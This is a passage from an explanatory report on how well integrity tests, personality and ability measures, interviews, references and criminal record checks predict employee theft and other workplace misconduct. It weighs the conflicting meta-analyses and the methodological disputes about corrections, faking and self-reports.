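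To check how much depended on their corrections, Ones and colleagues repeated every analysis, adjusting only for chance, and still found that the tests predicted misconduct across settings. This supports their claim that the tests work to some extent, but not the size of their largest estimates. *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, Schoen's commentary on more recent corrections, goes further and calls it "a dubious practice" to use corrected validities for selection at all. An employer can avoid much of this problem by asking for the uncorrected figure first, and then for evidence to justify each correction.

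### The 2012 review

Van Iddekinge and colleagues started from the complaint that much of the research on integrity tests was weak and came from unpublished work by the companies selling the tests. They included only studies that met professional standards for validating tests and that related individuals' scores to their behavior at work. That left 104 studies covering 134 separate groups of people. The test companies and outsiders had written roughly equal numbers of these studies.

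As in the earlier review, the average correlation with misconduct of all kinds (.26, or .32 after correction) depended heavily on how the misconduct was measured. The corrected correlation was .42 for self-reports, .15 for employee records and .11 for reports from other people. Assuming the records were as reliable as the other measures, the .15 corresponds to an uncorrected correlation of about .12. The correlation with leaving the company was even lower, at .09.

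Self-reports have weaknesses, but Ones and colleagues would not assume that records are the better measure. They cited research on juvenile delinquents in which admitted and actual behavior correlated at about .50. That correlation is substantial, but many people could still misbehave and deny it. Employers most want to find these people, and a test's high correlation with admissions is weak evidence that it will find them.

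The two reviews differ most on misconduct recorded by someone other than the test-taker. The 1992 review gives a correlation of .32 overall, and .39 or .29 for applicants followed over time. The 2012 review gives .15 or .11. Only the 1992 figures are corrected for range restriction, which explains part of the gap but not most of it, since removing the correction lowers the .39 only to about .32.

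Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that test publishers reported better results than other researchers did. The average corrected correlation between test scores and job performance was .27 in publishers' studies and .12 in other studies. This comparison doesn't show whether there is a similar gap for theft or other misconduct, but it gives employers a reason to ask who conducted a study.

### The objections

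Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012) replied in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* that the new review covered only part of the available evidence. They examined its data and found that some of the scales it counted as integrity tests were not integrity tests. They also criticized how it handled range restriction. Their most serious complaint was that it never sorted the studies by all the relevant features at once, which they had done.

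That last complaint is reasonable, because the earlier review showed that a single comparison can mislead when the kind of test, the source of the data and the timing of a study tend to vary together. The corrected .15 for records may mix predictive and concurrent studies, and overt and personality-based tests. Sorting the studies in more detail could have produced a higher figure for some combination that employers care about, but it could equally have produced a lower one.

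Ones and colleagues also argued that the gap between test publishers' results and outsiders' results doesn't prove bias, because other explanations are possible and, in their view, likely. For example, publishers might study their tests in workplaces that suit the tests better. The review by Ones and colleagues had found almost no relation between the size of a coefficient and whether its source was published. But test publishers' studies can also appear in journals, so this finding doesn't show whether publishers get better results than outsiders.

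The publishers defended themselves in a separate comment, *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012). They agreed with the new review that integrity tests are meaningfully related to misconduct, but thought it played down this result in favor of weaker ones for job performance, training and turnover. They questioned how it had coded some older statistics and corrected for unreliable measures, and they objected to any suggestion that publishers produce biased research. They also pointed out that employers usually combine integrity tests with other hiring methods. Harris and Jones had a stake in both the industry and the older literature, since they had written some of the studies that the 1992 review used.

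Their most substantial objection was that the new review left out laboratory experiments, studies that compared the scores of contrasting groups (such as convicted criminals and ordinary applicants), and studies that tracked a chain's losses before and after it began testing applicants. An employer might find the last kind more persuasive than any correlation, because it is paying for lower losses. But a chain that starts testing applicants may also install cameras or replace its managers. Even if the test caused the whole improvement, the result would not show how accurately it had judged any one applicant.

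The earlier review gives the publishers little support on this point. Ones and colleagues wrote in 1992 that drops in company losses and comparisons between criminals and other people were not, by themselves, convincing evidence that a test works in hiring. They treated such results as evidence about what the tests measure.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) answered both sets of critics in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*. They had chosen studies to fit their question, which was how well the tests predict what individual workers do. Only about 30 percent of the studies they could obtain from the earlier review met their criteria. They also analyzed some of the types of study they had excluded, and those that compared integrity tests with polygraph results gave corrected validities as high as .80. A polygraph result is an examiner's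 judgment of whether someone is lying, and an applicant can fail without ever stealing from the employer. Including such studies would make the tests look much better without showing that they predict conduct at work.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues argued that the other disputed choices would make little or no difference to their results. They also described their attempts to get studies and other information from their critics. Test publishers are still involved in this research. *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors* (Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues, accepted in June 2026) examines how personality traits contribute to misconduct. Three of the four researchers work for Hogan Assessment Systems, which publishes personality tests, and a Hogan scale was among the integrity tests in the 1992 review.

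### An attempt to reconcile the reviews

The journal also invited two psychologists from outside both teams, Sackett and Schmitt, to compare the reviews. In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (2012), they looked only at studies that tested applicants, followed them over time and did not rely on self-reports. This removed several of the differences between the reviews, but the results still conflicted.

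Sackett and colleagues later recounted that the earlier review had 23 studies of job performance, with an average correlation of .25, and the later one had 24, with an average of .11. Each review's studies covered roughly 7,000 people in total. If every study had been measuring the same underlying correlation, chance would seldom separate averages from samples this large by more than about .03. Statistical correction cannot have created the gap either, because both averages are uncorrected.

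Sackett and Schmitt judged that neither the rules for excluding studies, nor the corrections, nor chance was a likely explanation for the difference between the two teams' results, even allowing for real differences between studies. The remaining possibility is a difference in the data, such as which studies each team obtained and what numbers it took from them. Nobody could check this, because neither team had published a full list of the results it used. Many of the earlier team's results came from unpublished material that test publishers had supplied and outsiders could not get.

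Their conclusion also weakens the defense that Van Iddekinge and colleagues got lower figures in the later review because they excluded bad studies. That may explain the lower overall averages, since few of the older studies met their standards, but it does not seem to explain the lower figures for the studies most like real hiring.

After making their own corrections, Sackett and colleagues estimated the validity of integrity tests for predicting job performance at .44 from the earlier review and .18 from the later one, then averaged the two to get .31. The average is a reasonable summary if both teams drew fair samples of the same research, but it is wrong if one of them made a serious mistake. Sackett and colleagues put the standard deviation of validity across settings at .20, which means the true value could be below .05 in about one setting in ten.

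The safest reading is that the tests have a real but weak relationship with the misconduct employers detect. The earlier review's .13 for theft is close to the later one's .15 for employee records, though the two figures cover different conduct. Relying on .39 would require explaining why the later reviewers found a much weaker relationship when they looked for the same kind.

### The dispute over range restriction

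In a current table of hiring methods, the estimated validity of integrity tests for predicting job performance has fallen from .41 to .31. The table comes from the argument by Sackett and colleagues that psychologists had routinely corrected too much for range restriction. That dispute has little to do with the fall for integrity tests or with how well the tests predict misconduct.

The argument turns on how an employer chose the workers who later took part in a study. Suppose it hired them by interview, and a researcher then gave them an integrity test. Choosing by interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that people who interview well also score well on the test. If $u_Z$ is the spread of interview scores among those hired as a share of the spread among all applicants, and $r$ is the correlation between interview and test, then the same share for test scores is

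$$u_X = \sqrt{1 - r^2(1 - u_Z^2)}$$

Hiring the better half of applicants gives a $u_Z$ of about .60. Sackett and colleagues found that among five common hiring methods, including integrity tests, the highest correlation between any two was .37. With that value, the formula gives a $u_X$ of about .96, so a researcher should raise the observed correlation by only about 5 percent. If the interview and test correlated at .90, $u_X$ would be about .69 and the increase would be about 44 percent.

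Earlier reviewers usually based their correction on the few studies that reported how widely applicants' scores varied. Those studies tended to be predictive, but the reviewers applied the correction to concurrent studies too.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the assumptions behind the advice not to correct concurrent studies. They argued that the correlation between a new test and the employer's original basis for hiring could plausibly reach .90 if that basis was an overall judgment of who was most suitable. They also thought employers commonly hired 30 percent of applicants or fewer, and argued that the formula Sackett and colleagues used had made range restriction look milder than it was. Roth was also one of the reviewers who had produced the low estimates for integrity tests, so the dispute is not simply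 between the tests' defenders and their critics.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favor correction whenever researchers have the information to do it properly. But researchers seldom publish how the employer originally chose its workers. The disagreement is largely about facts missing from the original studies, so better formulas alone are unlikely to end it.

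Integrity tests are an exception in this debate. Sackett and colleagues agreed with correcting the estimates for job performance, because both reviews had based their main estimates on predictive studies of applicants and had taken their corrections from suitable data. They raised the earlier review's figure from .41 to .44 because they thought its method had corrected slightly too little. The estimate fell to .31 because they averaged .44 with the later review's .18.

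The logic does apply to some of the older figures for misconduct, because the 1992 review corrected for range restriction in concurrent studies as well as predictive ones. Without that correction, the overall average would fall from .47 to about .40, which is still above the later review's .32. Disagreement about range restriction therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the two reviews.

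### Faking

Job applicants have an obvious reason to claim stricter views on theft than they hold. The 1992 review contains signs that applicants hold back, such as the much weaker link between their test scores and the misconduct they admit. Ones and colleagues nevertheless argued that faking does not destroy the tests' value, because applicants in their predictive studies had the usual reasons to fake and their scores still correlated with what they did later. Harris and colleagues criticized the 2012 review for giving an incomplete account of how well the tests resist faking.

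However, a correlation describes the whole group of applicants, and an employer hires from the top. Suppose that 100 people apply for jobs and 20 of them would steal. Five of the 20 know what the test is looking for and get the five best scores. The other 15 answer frankly and get the 15 worst. The correlation between scores and honesty is then about .35, stronger than most of the correlations with recorded misconduct. If the employer hires the top 50, only 10 percent of its new staff would steal, compared with 20 percent of all applicants. But the five who would steal are all in the top 10, so they would make up half of the new staff if the employer hired only 10 people.

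Real applicants don't fall into such clear groups, but the example shows why a respectable correlation among applicants does not rule out harm from faking. Faking does the most damage when the best fakers are also the most likely to misbehave and the employer is very selective. If faking raised every applicant's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change and faking would do no harm.

People can learn to do better on integrity tests. *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* (1996) reported an experiment in which everyone took both an overt test and a covert one, whose purpose was less obvious. Some people simply took the tests, some were told to make a good impression, and others were coached for the overt test, the covert test or both. The coaching consisted of simple rules for answering and advice on avoiding high scores on the scales that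 flag suspicious answers. The experiment found strong evidence that coaching worked on the overt test. Later research suggests that coached people may gain little over those who simply try to look good.

Such experiments show what people can do when told to, which may be more than most applicants attempt. Comparing how well a test works when a job is at stake with how well it works when nothing is at stake is a better guide. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, a recent meta-analysis by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, made this comparison for personality tests. It found that the tests were consistently more valid in low-stakes settings, such as assessments of current employees, than among applicants. The difference remained in matched samples.

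This appears to conflict with the 1992 review, in which personality-based integrity tests predicted recorded misconduct about equally well for applicants and employees. Loy and colleagues studied personality tests in general, and integrity tests may behave differently. But the 1992 review compared studies of different workplaces, whereas matching removes some of the differences between workplaces. If the newer result also holds for integrity tests, a publisher that tries out its test on current employees, who have little to gain by faking, will overstate how well it works on applicants.

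## Personality tests, ability tests, interviews and references

Ordinary personality tests predict misconduct about as well as integrity tests do, as one would expect if both mostly measure conscientiousness. The link between scores and misconduct is usually weaker when someone other than the worker reports the misconduct. Mental ability tests predict misconduct poorly or not at all. The main estimates for interviews and situational judgment tests are of how well they predict job performance, not misconduct.

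### The Big Five traits

Most of this research uses the Big Five, a model of personality with five broad traits: conscientiousness, agreeableness (being cooperative and considerate), emotional stability, extraversion and openness to experience. Test takers rate how accurately statements about their habits and feelings describe them. Few of the statements are about theft. Psychologists expect three of the traits to hold back the impulses that lead to misconduct. Conscientious people keep long-term goals in view, agreeable people want to stay on good terms with others, and emotionally stable people are slower to act on anger or distress.

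*Interpersonal Deviance, Organizational Deviance, and Their Common Correlates* (Berry, Ones and Sackett, 2007) combined earlier studies of misconduct against the organization and against other people. The two correlated at .62, so workers who do one tend to do the other. Of the Big Five personality traits, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability had the strongest links with both kinds of misconduct, while demographic characteristics had almost no link with either.

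*Clusters of General Counterproductive Behavior and Associated Personality Profiles* (Wilmot, Ones and Wiernik, August 2026) is the largest collection of such results. It draws on 46 articles that combined more than 1,200 studies of over 850,000 people. It also covers behavior outside work, such as cheating at college, dangerous driving and problem gambling. The results for workplace misconduct are below. Most of the correlations are negative, which means that people with higher scores misbehave less.

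| Trait | Self-reports and objective measures: uncorrected | Corrected | Ratings by other people: uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −.29 | −.37 | −.15 | −.22 |
| Agreeableness | −.28 | −.36 | −.18 | −.26 |
| Emotional stability | −.17 | −.20 | −.04 | −.06 |
| Openness | −.09 | −.11 | −.10 | −.15 |
| Extraversion | −.05 | −.07 | .03 | .04 |

Together, the five traits explain about 20 percent of the variance in workplace misconduct, or about 12 percent when other people rate the misconduct. Both figures are higher than an employer could achieve, because Wilmot and colleagues corrected for random error in both the personality scores and the measures of misconduct. Based on the uncorrected correlations, conscientiousness and agreeableness together explain about 13 percent of the variance, or about 4 percent when other people rate the misconduct.

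Reviewers of integrity tests usually correct only the misconduct measure. The same correction here gives conscientiousness a correlation with misconduct of about .32, ignoring the sign, which matches the 2012 review's average for integrity tests. An employer that already uses a good conscientiousness scale may therefore gain little by adding an integrity test.

The figure for agreeableness depends on a judgment about weighting. Wilmot and colleagues combined three earlier meta-analyses using a method that gives more weight to a meta-analysis whose studies agree closely. One of the three covered only three studies, which agreed very closely. With the usual weights, the combined correlation would have been −.27. They instead assumed that the results of those three studies varied as much as those in the largest meta-analysis, and got −.36. Their choice is sensible, since three studies can easily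 agree by luck, but the difference shows how much an average over thousands of people can depend on a few small studies.

*The Personality Patterns That Predict Counterproductive Behavior* (Wilmot, 2026), a summary for employers, advises them to look at how traits combine instead of screening for one trait at a time. The analysis behind this advice divides the traits' predictive power into what an employer would get by averaging all five scores and what it would gain by giving some traits more weight than others. Wilmot and colleagues call the second part the pattern. It does not require one trait to change the effect of another, so an employer that gives more weight to conscientiousness than to openness is already using a pattern. For workplace misconduct overall, the plain average accounts for about 12 of the 20 percentage points and the weighting for about 7.

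Wilmot also writes that bad apples "tend to be bad wherever they go". The synthesis supports this only indirectly. It shows that similar combinations of traits go with stealing from an employer, cheating at college and driving dangerously. But those results come from different studies of different people, so they do not show that the same individuals do all three. QIC-WD cautions that meta-analyses in this field have measured associations rather than causes. An employer can still use a trait to forecast misconduct when hiring, but the lack of causal evidence weakens Wilmot's advice to tailor supervision and training to an employee's profile.

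### A trait for honesty

The Big Five has no separate trait for honesty. The HEXACO model adds one, honesty-humility, the tendency to be genuine and fair with others. Its other traits resemble the Big Five, though it divides some of them differently. If misconduct mostly involves exploiting people, honesty-humility should predict it better than traits that concern tidiness or temper.

*Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model* (Pletzer, Oostrom and colleagues, 2020) combined 29 studies and found a corrected correlation of −.42 between honesty-humility and workplace misconduct, based on 8,875 people. The correlation for conscientiousness was −.39. Fairness, the tendency to avoid fraud, is one of four narrower scales that make up honesty-humility, and it predicted misconduct better than the whole trait, with a correlation of −.52. Modesty (−.30) and greed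 avoidance (−.25) were much weaker predictors, so averaging all four scales hides how well fairness predicts misconduct.

Pletzer and colleagues obtained the original data for nine of the studies, covering 2,570 people. All six HEXACO traits together explained 24 percent of the variance in misconduct. Fairness alone explained 19 percent, adding diligence raised that to 24 percent, and adding prudence raised it to 26 percent. These three short scales did slightly better than the six full traits, so they might appeal to an employer that wants a shorter test.

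Fairness probably predicts so well partly because it resembles the outcome. Asking people whether they would commit fraud is close to asking whether they already have. Such questions are useful when people answer frankly, but less so when they hide past fraud. Seven of the nine datasets used the self-reported Workplace Deviance Scale. Only one of the 29 samples, with 260 people, is labeled as applicants.

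Wilmot and colleagues also found that, after correction, the HEXACO traits explained 30 percent of the variance in workplace misconduct, compared with 20 percent for the Big Five. They gave a separate figure for misconduct rated by other people for the Big Five but not for the HEXACO, so it is unclear how much of the HEXACO's advantage would remain with such ratings.

### Psychopathy and other dark traits

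Some researchers look for traits that might drive misconduct, rather than for weak restraints against it. One such trait is psychopathy, a mixture of callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness that varies by degree in the general population. Someone who cares little about other people's losses, or about being punished later, has less reason not to steal. Researchers often study psychopathy together with narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), and call the three the Dark Triad.

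An influential 2012 meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues estimated that the Dark Triad explained about 28 percent of the variance in misconduct, but found only a weak link for psychopathy. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, combined 166 samples totaling 49,350 people and found instead that psychopathy substantially increases misconduct. The effects were mostly stronger for secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and emotionally volatile form, than for primary psychopathy, the cold and fearless form. A recruiter who looks only for calm manipulators could therefore miss the candidates who pose the greater risk.

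The relationships in Roth and Klehe's data also varied with workers' age, tenure and rank, and with how researchers ran the studies. An average across all these workers may not apply to a long-serving senior administrator.

Testing for dark traits may add little to a good general personality test. *Comparing models of counterproductive workplace behaviors* reports that the Big Five predicted misconduct better than the Dark Triad did, and that agreeableness and conscientiousness alone gave the simplest adequate model. But a later study by Ellen and colleagues found that the Dark Triad explained some misconduct that the Big Five did not. Both results are plausible because callousness overlaps heavily but not completely with low agreeableness, as does impulsiveness with low conscientiousness.

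Few studies in this field include people known to have committed serious offenses. Navas, París and colleagues (2025) studied 118 people convicted of economic crimes and found that those with more pronounced dark personality traits, and those more inclined to make excuses for wrongdoing, tended to have committed more workplace misconduct. Because everyone in the sample had a conviction, the results cannot show whether a test given before hiring would have distinguished them from honest colleagues.

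In the 2026 study of Hogan scales, Boudreaux and colleagues, most of them employees of the tests' publisher, examined whether measuring traits that cause trouble under pressure, in addition to ordinary traits, improves predictions of misconduct. They recruited 762 people through two online platforms and kept about 700 after excluding those who had no job or answered carelessly. Participants answered 360 personality questions and rated how often they had committed 11 kinds of misconduct.

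Together, the 18 personality scales explained between 8 percent of the variance (for drug use and physical aggression) and 16 percent (for wasting time and verbal abuse). For theft, they explained 13 percent. In a sample of 700 people, 18 scales unrelated to conduct would explain about 2.6 percent by chance. Adjusting for this lowers the theft figure to about 11 percent.

Most participants also admitted to very little. The theft scale ran from 10, for someone who had never done any of the ten things listed, to 50, and the average score was 11.1. The results therefore depend heavily on the few people who admitted more. Participants had nothing at stake, and job applicants might answer differently. Even so, the results are modest for a publisher's study of its own tests, and do not suggest that the publisher exaggerated what the tests can do.

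The study also shows that similar scales from different publishers are not interchangeable. Hogan's nearest equivalent to agreeableness, Interpersonal Sensitivity, had almost no relationship with misconduct. Boudreaux and colleagues suggest that it measures tact more than concern for others. An employer cannot assume that a test will predict misconduct just because a similar trait did in a meta-analysis.

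### When one person reports both trait and conduct

Suppose two cashiers each steal goods once a month. One is hard on herself, so she describes herself as careless and admits the theft. The other thinks well of himself, so he describes himself as reliable and reports no theft. A study that relied on such self-reports would find that careless workers steal more, even though these two steal equally often.

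A general readiness to admit faults could make the correlation look much stronger, even if it influenced people's answers fairly weakly. Suppose conscientiousness and misconduct truly correlate at −.15, the uncorrected figure from other people's ratings. If this readiness accounted for about 16 percent of the variance in each questionnaire, the measured correlation would be −.29, the figure from self-reports and objective measures.

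The table of Big Five results partly fits this explanation. When other people rate the misconduct, the uncorrected correlation for conscientiousness falls by about half, which chance would not easily explain, and emotional stability loses almost all its predictive value. People with low emotional stability tend to view themselves negatively, so they may report more misconduct without committing more. But openness predicts other people's ratings at least as well as it predicts the combined self-reports and objective measures, though the figure for ratings comes from only 890 people.

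Older evidence suggests otherwise. Wilmot and colleagues include a 1992 meta-analysis by Hough of what they call irresponsible behavior, such as poor attendance, disciplinary action and substance use. All the evidence came from other people's ratings or objective measures, but conscientiousness still correlated with this behavior at −.25 across 37 studies and 59,076 people. After correction, the correlation was −.37, the same as the figure that includes self-reports.

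Inflation could therefore account for between none and about two-fifths of the corrected correlation for conscientiousness. The two sets of outside evidence may differ because they cover different acts. Attendance and discipline are recorded in files, whereas a colleague asked to rate someone's honesty may have seen little evidence of it. An employer worried about absence can probably rely on the higher figure. Neither kind of evidence is good for secret theft or secret misuse of data.

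Other people's ratings of a worker's misconduct can also be inaccurate. *Revisiting the Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Harris-Watson, Miller and Carter, 2024) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which workers reported slightly more misconduct of their own than other people reported about them. If raters miss acts that unconscientious workers commit, their ratings will understate how well conscientiousness predicts misconduct.

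Some researchers leave time between the personality test and the questions about conduct, so that a passing mood cannot affect both. Pletzer and colleagues found notably weaker correlations in studies that did this, especially for honesty-humility and its fairness scale. Most of those studies also used a longer version of the test, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the delay. A delay also doesn't remove lasting influences, such as a person's habit of denying faults.

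Having a job at stake gives applicants a further reason to describe themselves favorably. Wilmot and colleagues report a correlation of .28 between having a job at stake and conscientiousness scores. If the two groups were equal in size, applicants would score about 0.6 standard deviations higher than people with no job at stake. Compared with a publisher's norms based on current employees, an ordinary group of applicants would therefore look unusually conscientious.

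### Mental ability

Ability tests avoid part of this problem, because people cannot raise their score by claiming to be clever. The main argument for using them to screen for misconduct comes from criminology. Researchers have found that people with lower scores commit more offenses on average, even after accounting for their family's social and economic position. More able people may hold back because they are better at foreseeing the consequences of their actions. The narrower argument that they reason better about right and wrong has found little support.

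In 2007, Dilchert and colleagues made the first direct test of whether ability scores predict misconduct at work. They found that workers with higher scores engaged in somewhat less misconduct. Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the available studies in 2014 and found no clear relationship. The meta-analysis deserves more weight than any one study, so an employer should not expect an ability test to screen out dishonest applicants.

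One possible explanation for the conflict is that clever workers are better at avoiding detection. Higher ability would then go with less misconduct recorded in company files, but not with better conduct.

Harris-Watson and colleagues proposed another explanation, that ability should matter mostly for people with poor self-control, because foreseeing consequences helps only those who feel some urge to misbehave. They combined conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability into one score called stability, and predicted that higher ability would reduce misconduct among people with low stability and make little difference to the rest. This would also explain why criminologists find an effect and workplace researchers often do not. Criminologists mostly study adolescents, whereas workplace researchers study employees, and employers have already turned away or dismissed many of the least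 stable adults.

To test this, they gave puzzles and personality questionnaires to two online samples of full-time workers in the United States (1,412 and 1,241 people) and asked about their misconduct. In both samples, among people with low stability, those with higher ability reported less misconduct. This was clear only for people well below average in stability in the first sample, but it also held for people of average stability in the second.

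Harris-Watson and colleagues report that stability accounted for 78 percent of the variation in the link between ability and misconduct in the first sample, and 35 percent in the second. These percentages don't describe variation in misconduct itself. Each sample was large enough to detect an effect that explained only 0.6 percent of the variance in misconduct, and the effects they found were close to that size or larger. An earlier study of aggression in boys found the reverse pattern, with verbal intelligence mattering more for those with good self-control. The proposal is a reasonable explanation of the conflicting results, but it gives employers little reason to start using ability tests to screen for misconduct.

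### Interviews, judgment tests and references

In a structured interview, an employer can ask every applicant what they did when they noticed a mistake in their own favor, and score the answers against a fixed scale. Asking about past conduct, or a concrete plan for a difficult situation, is meant to give better evidence of character than asking for general claims about it. But the interviewer usually has only the applicant's word for what happened.

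A situational judgment test describes a problem at work, such as a colleague asking for help covering up a shortage, and offers several responses to choose from. Applicants who pick the honest response show that they recognize it, but not that they would choose it with money in front of them and nobody watching, since a dishonest applicant may also know the right answer.

In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues examined both methods, along with ability tests, conscientiousness tests, integrity tests and questionnaires about people's life history, as predictors of job performance. The average validity of .42 for structured interviews is also for predicting job performance. Neither result measures how well these methods predict theft, sabotage or misuse of access.

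We can't assume that hiring methods predict misconduct as well as they predict performance. Supervisors take misconduct into account when they rate performance, so the two outcomes overlap, but they can only count what they have noticed. An accountant who embezzles may have excellent ratings until someone checks the books. Employers have long used ability tests to predict performance, for example, but Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues found no clear link between ability and misconduct.

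Unlike the other methods, references can draw on what someone else saw the applicant do at work. Berry, Lievens and colleagues did not include references among the six methods they compared, so their research provides no figure for how well references predict job performance, let alone misconduct. The value of a reference depends on whether the former employer noticed any misconduct and is willing to mention it.

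Undetected misconduct limits how much references can help. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants stole from their last employer, and that the employer caught 6 of them and reports every case it knows about. Rejecting those 6 leaves 94 applicants, of whom 24 stole, so the share of thieves falls only from 30 percent to about 26 percent. The improvement will be even smaller if the former employer stays silent about some cases to avoid a dispute, or if the applicant chooses a friendly referee.

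### What combining methods adds

An employer can use several weak methods together. How much this helps depends on how far they overlap. If two methods correlate with misconduct at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and with each other at $r_{12}$, the share of variance they explain together is

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

In real data, agreeableness and conscientiousness have uncorrected correlations of .18 and .15 with misconduct rated by other people, ignoring the signs, and they correlate with each other at .27. The formula gives a combined correlation of about .21, a small gain over the .18 for agreeableness alone.

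The next table extends this to more methods, on the assumption that each has a .15 correlation with misconduct and that every pair overlaps equally. The middle row uses an overlap of .37, the highest in Sackett and colleagues' comparison of hiring methods.

| Correlation between methods | Two methods | Four methods | The most that any number could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .21 | .30 | No limit below 1 |
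| .37 | .18 | .21 | .25 |
| .70 | .16 | .17 | .18 |

Combining four methods with no overlap would double the correlation, from .15 to .30, and explain 9 percent of the variance instead of about 2 percent. Combining four very similar questionnaires would add almost nothing. Real methods that differ in kind should fall between these cases, but an employer that adds a conscientiousness test to an integrity test is probably closer to the second.

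Studies that combine many scales show similarly shrinking gains. In Pletzer and colleagues' data, the first three narrow scales explained 26 percent of the variance in misconduct, and the other 21 raised this only to 29 percent. In the Hogan study, the scale most closely correlated with theft explained about 4 percent of the variance alone, and all 18 together explained 13 percent. These studies rely mostly on workers' own reports of their conduct, so the gains may be smaller for misconduct that someone else observes.

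Berry, Lievens and colleagues found that leaving ability tests out of a combination of selection methods generally made little or no difference to how well it predicted job performance. Leaving them out also substantially reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white applicants would be hired. An employer concerned about misconduct has even less reason to include an ability test, unless the job requires one.

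The most useful addition should be a method that does not depend on the applicant's own account. A dishonest applicant can give the same false answers on a second personality questionnaire, but a former supervisor may know something that contradicts them. The formula supports this because methods with different sources of error should overlap less. The employer would still need to know how well the new method predicts misconduct by itself.

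## Criminal records, credit checks and earlier misconduct

A background check uses what courts, lenders or regulators have recorded about an applicant rather than the applicant's own answers. Criminal record checks are common. Agan, Garin and colleagues (2025), in *Labor Market Impacts of Criminal Record Remediation*, surveyed 806 people in the United States who had recently been involved in hiring, and 68 percent said their firm ran them. Employers run background checks on the assumption that people who have broken rules before will probably do so again.

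That assumption is much more accurate for misconduct in the same occupation than for crime in general. Among people who get hired, a criminal record predicts misconduct at work weakly or not at all. Financial advisers and doctors with earlier misconduct in their own field are several times as likely as their peers to get into trouble later, though most advisers with such a record have no new offense in a given year.

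### Relative and absolute risk

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 clerks without a criminal record steals from the safe, and 3 in 1,000 clerks with a record do. Clerks with a record are then three times as likely to steal, so their relative risk is 3. Their absolute risk is only 0.3 percent, and hiring 1,000 of them instead of 1,000 clerks without a record would lead to two more thefts. If the rates were 20 percent and 60 percent, the relative risk would still be 3, but the same choice would lead to 400 more thefts.

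An employer who knows only that people with a record are "three times as likely" to steal doesn't know how likely they are to steal. The relative risk shows how much the record reveals about a person, but to decide whether to hire them, the employer also needs the absolute risk and the likely cost of a theft.

### Convictions and later conduct

Studies of records often have to rely on what applicants disclose. *Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study* (Roberts, Harms and colleagues, 2007) instead used police computer records on participants in a project that has followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. A quarter of the males and 12 percent of the females had at least one conviction between the ages of 13 and 17, mainly for property crimes, drug crimes or violence. At 26, the 930 participants who had worked in the past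 year told interviewers in confidence whether they had committed any of 11 kinds of misconduct at work.

The correlation between teenage convictions and misconduct at work was −.01. In a sample of this size, chance would rarely move a correlation by more than about .06, so a strong link is very unlikely. Seventeen percent of participants had stolen things such as tools or office supplies, and those with convictions were slightly less likely to have done so (−.07). If that correlation compares people with and without a conviction, roughly 11 percent of those with a conviction stole, compared with 18 percent of those without. Only 1 percent admitted stealing money, too few to show whether convictions predict more serious theft.

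Roberts and colleagues offer several explanations. Teenagers with convictions may have learned their lesson or be more afraid of losing a job. Cleverer offenders may have escaped conviction and found good jobs, while those with many convictions may have spent less time employed and so had fewer chances to misbehave at work.

The same study suggests that juvenile court records predict poorly partly because they miss much teenage misbehavior. Participants whom clinicians had diagnosed with conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of violating other people's rights, committed somewhat more misconduct at work (a correlation of .11). But conduct disorder and convictions correlated at only .24, so many badly behaved teenagers had no convictions. Employers cannot use juvenile records anyway, and Roberts and colleagues caution that adult convictions might give different results.

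The largest study of adults comes from the US military, which can grant waivers to enlist people with serious criminal records. *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, by Lundquist, Pager and Strader, followed about 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009, including 4,862 with waivers for offenses equivalent to felonies. After allowing for education, branch of service and other factors, the study found no significant difference between recruits with these waivers and other recruits in how often they left early for misconduct or poor performance.

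They did find a difference in a narrower outcome, discharge for a legal offense. According to UMass Amherst's *Ex-Felons in the Military Are Promoted Faster, to Higher Ranks*, which summarizes the published version, the military discharged 6.6 percent of recruits with felony records for this reason, compared with 5 percent of those without. The relative risk is about 1.3, and the absolute difference is 16 recruits in every 1,000. Recruits with felony records were also 32 percent more likely than similar recruits to reach the rank of sergeant.

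Recruits with waivers for less serious crimes did worse, with odds of leaving early for misconduct or poor performance about 1.6 times those of recruits without waivers. Employers, however, tend to worry more about felonies. In Agan and colleagues' survey, 72 percent of respondents who knew how their firm's checks worked said it was more likely to hire someone with a misdemeanor than someone with a felony. The military result does not show that felons are safer to hire, because the military examines applicants with felonies more closely, and a waiver for minor crimes may point to a habit of repeated offending.

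*Criminal background and job performance*, by Minor, Persico and Weiss, studied 10,699 people hired for civilian sales and customer service jobs, mostly in call centers. About 11 percent had a criminal record. In sales, where employers dismissed 5.9 percent of staff for misconduct, a record raised the risk of such a dismissal by about 34 percent. This suggests rates of roughly 7.5 percent for staff with a record and 5.6 percent for the rest, or about two extra dismissals for every 100 people hired with a record. In customer service, where the overall rate was 3.1 percent, the increase was smaller and might have been due to chance.

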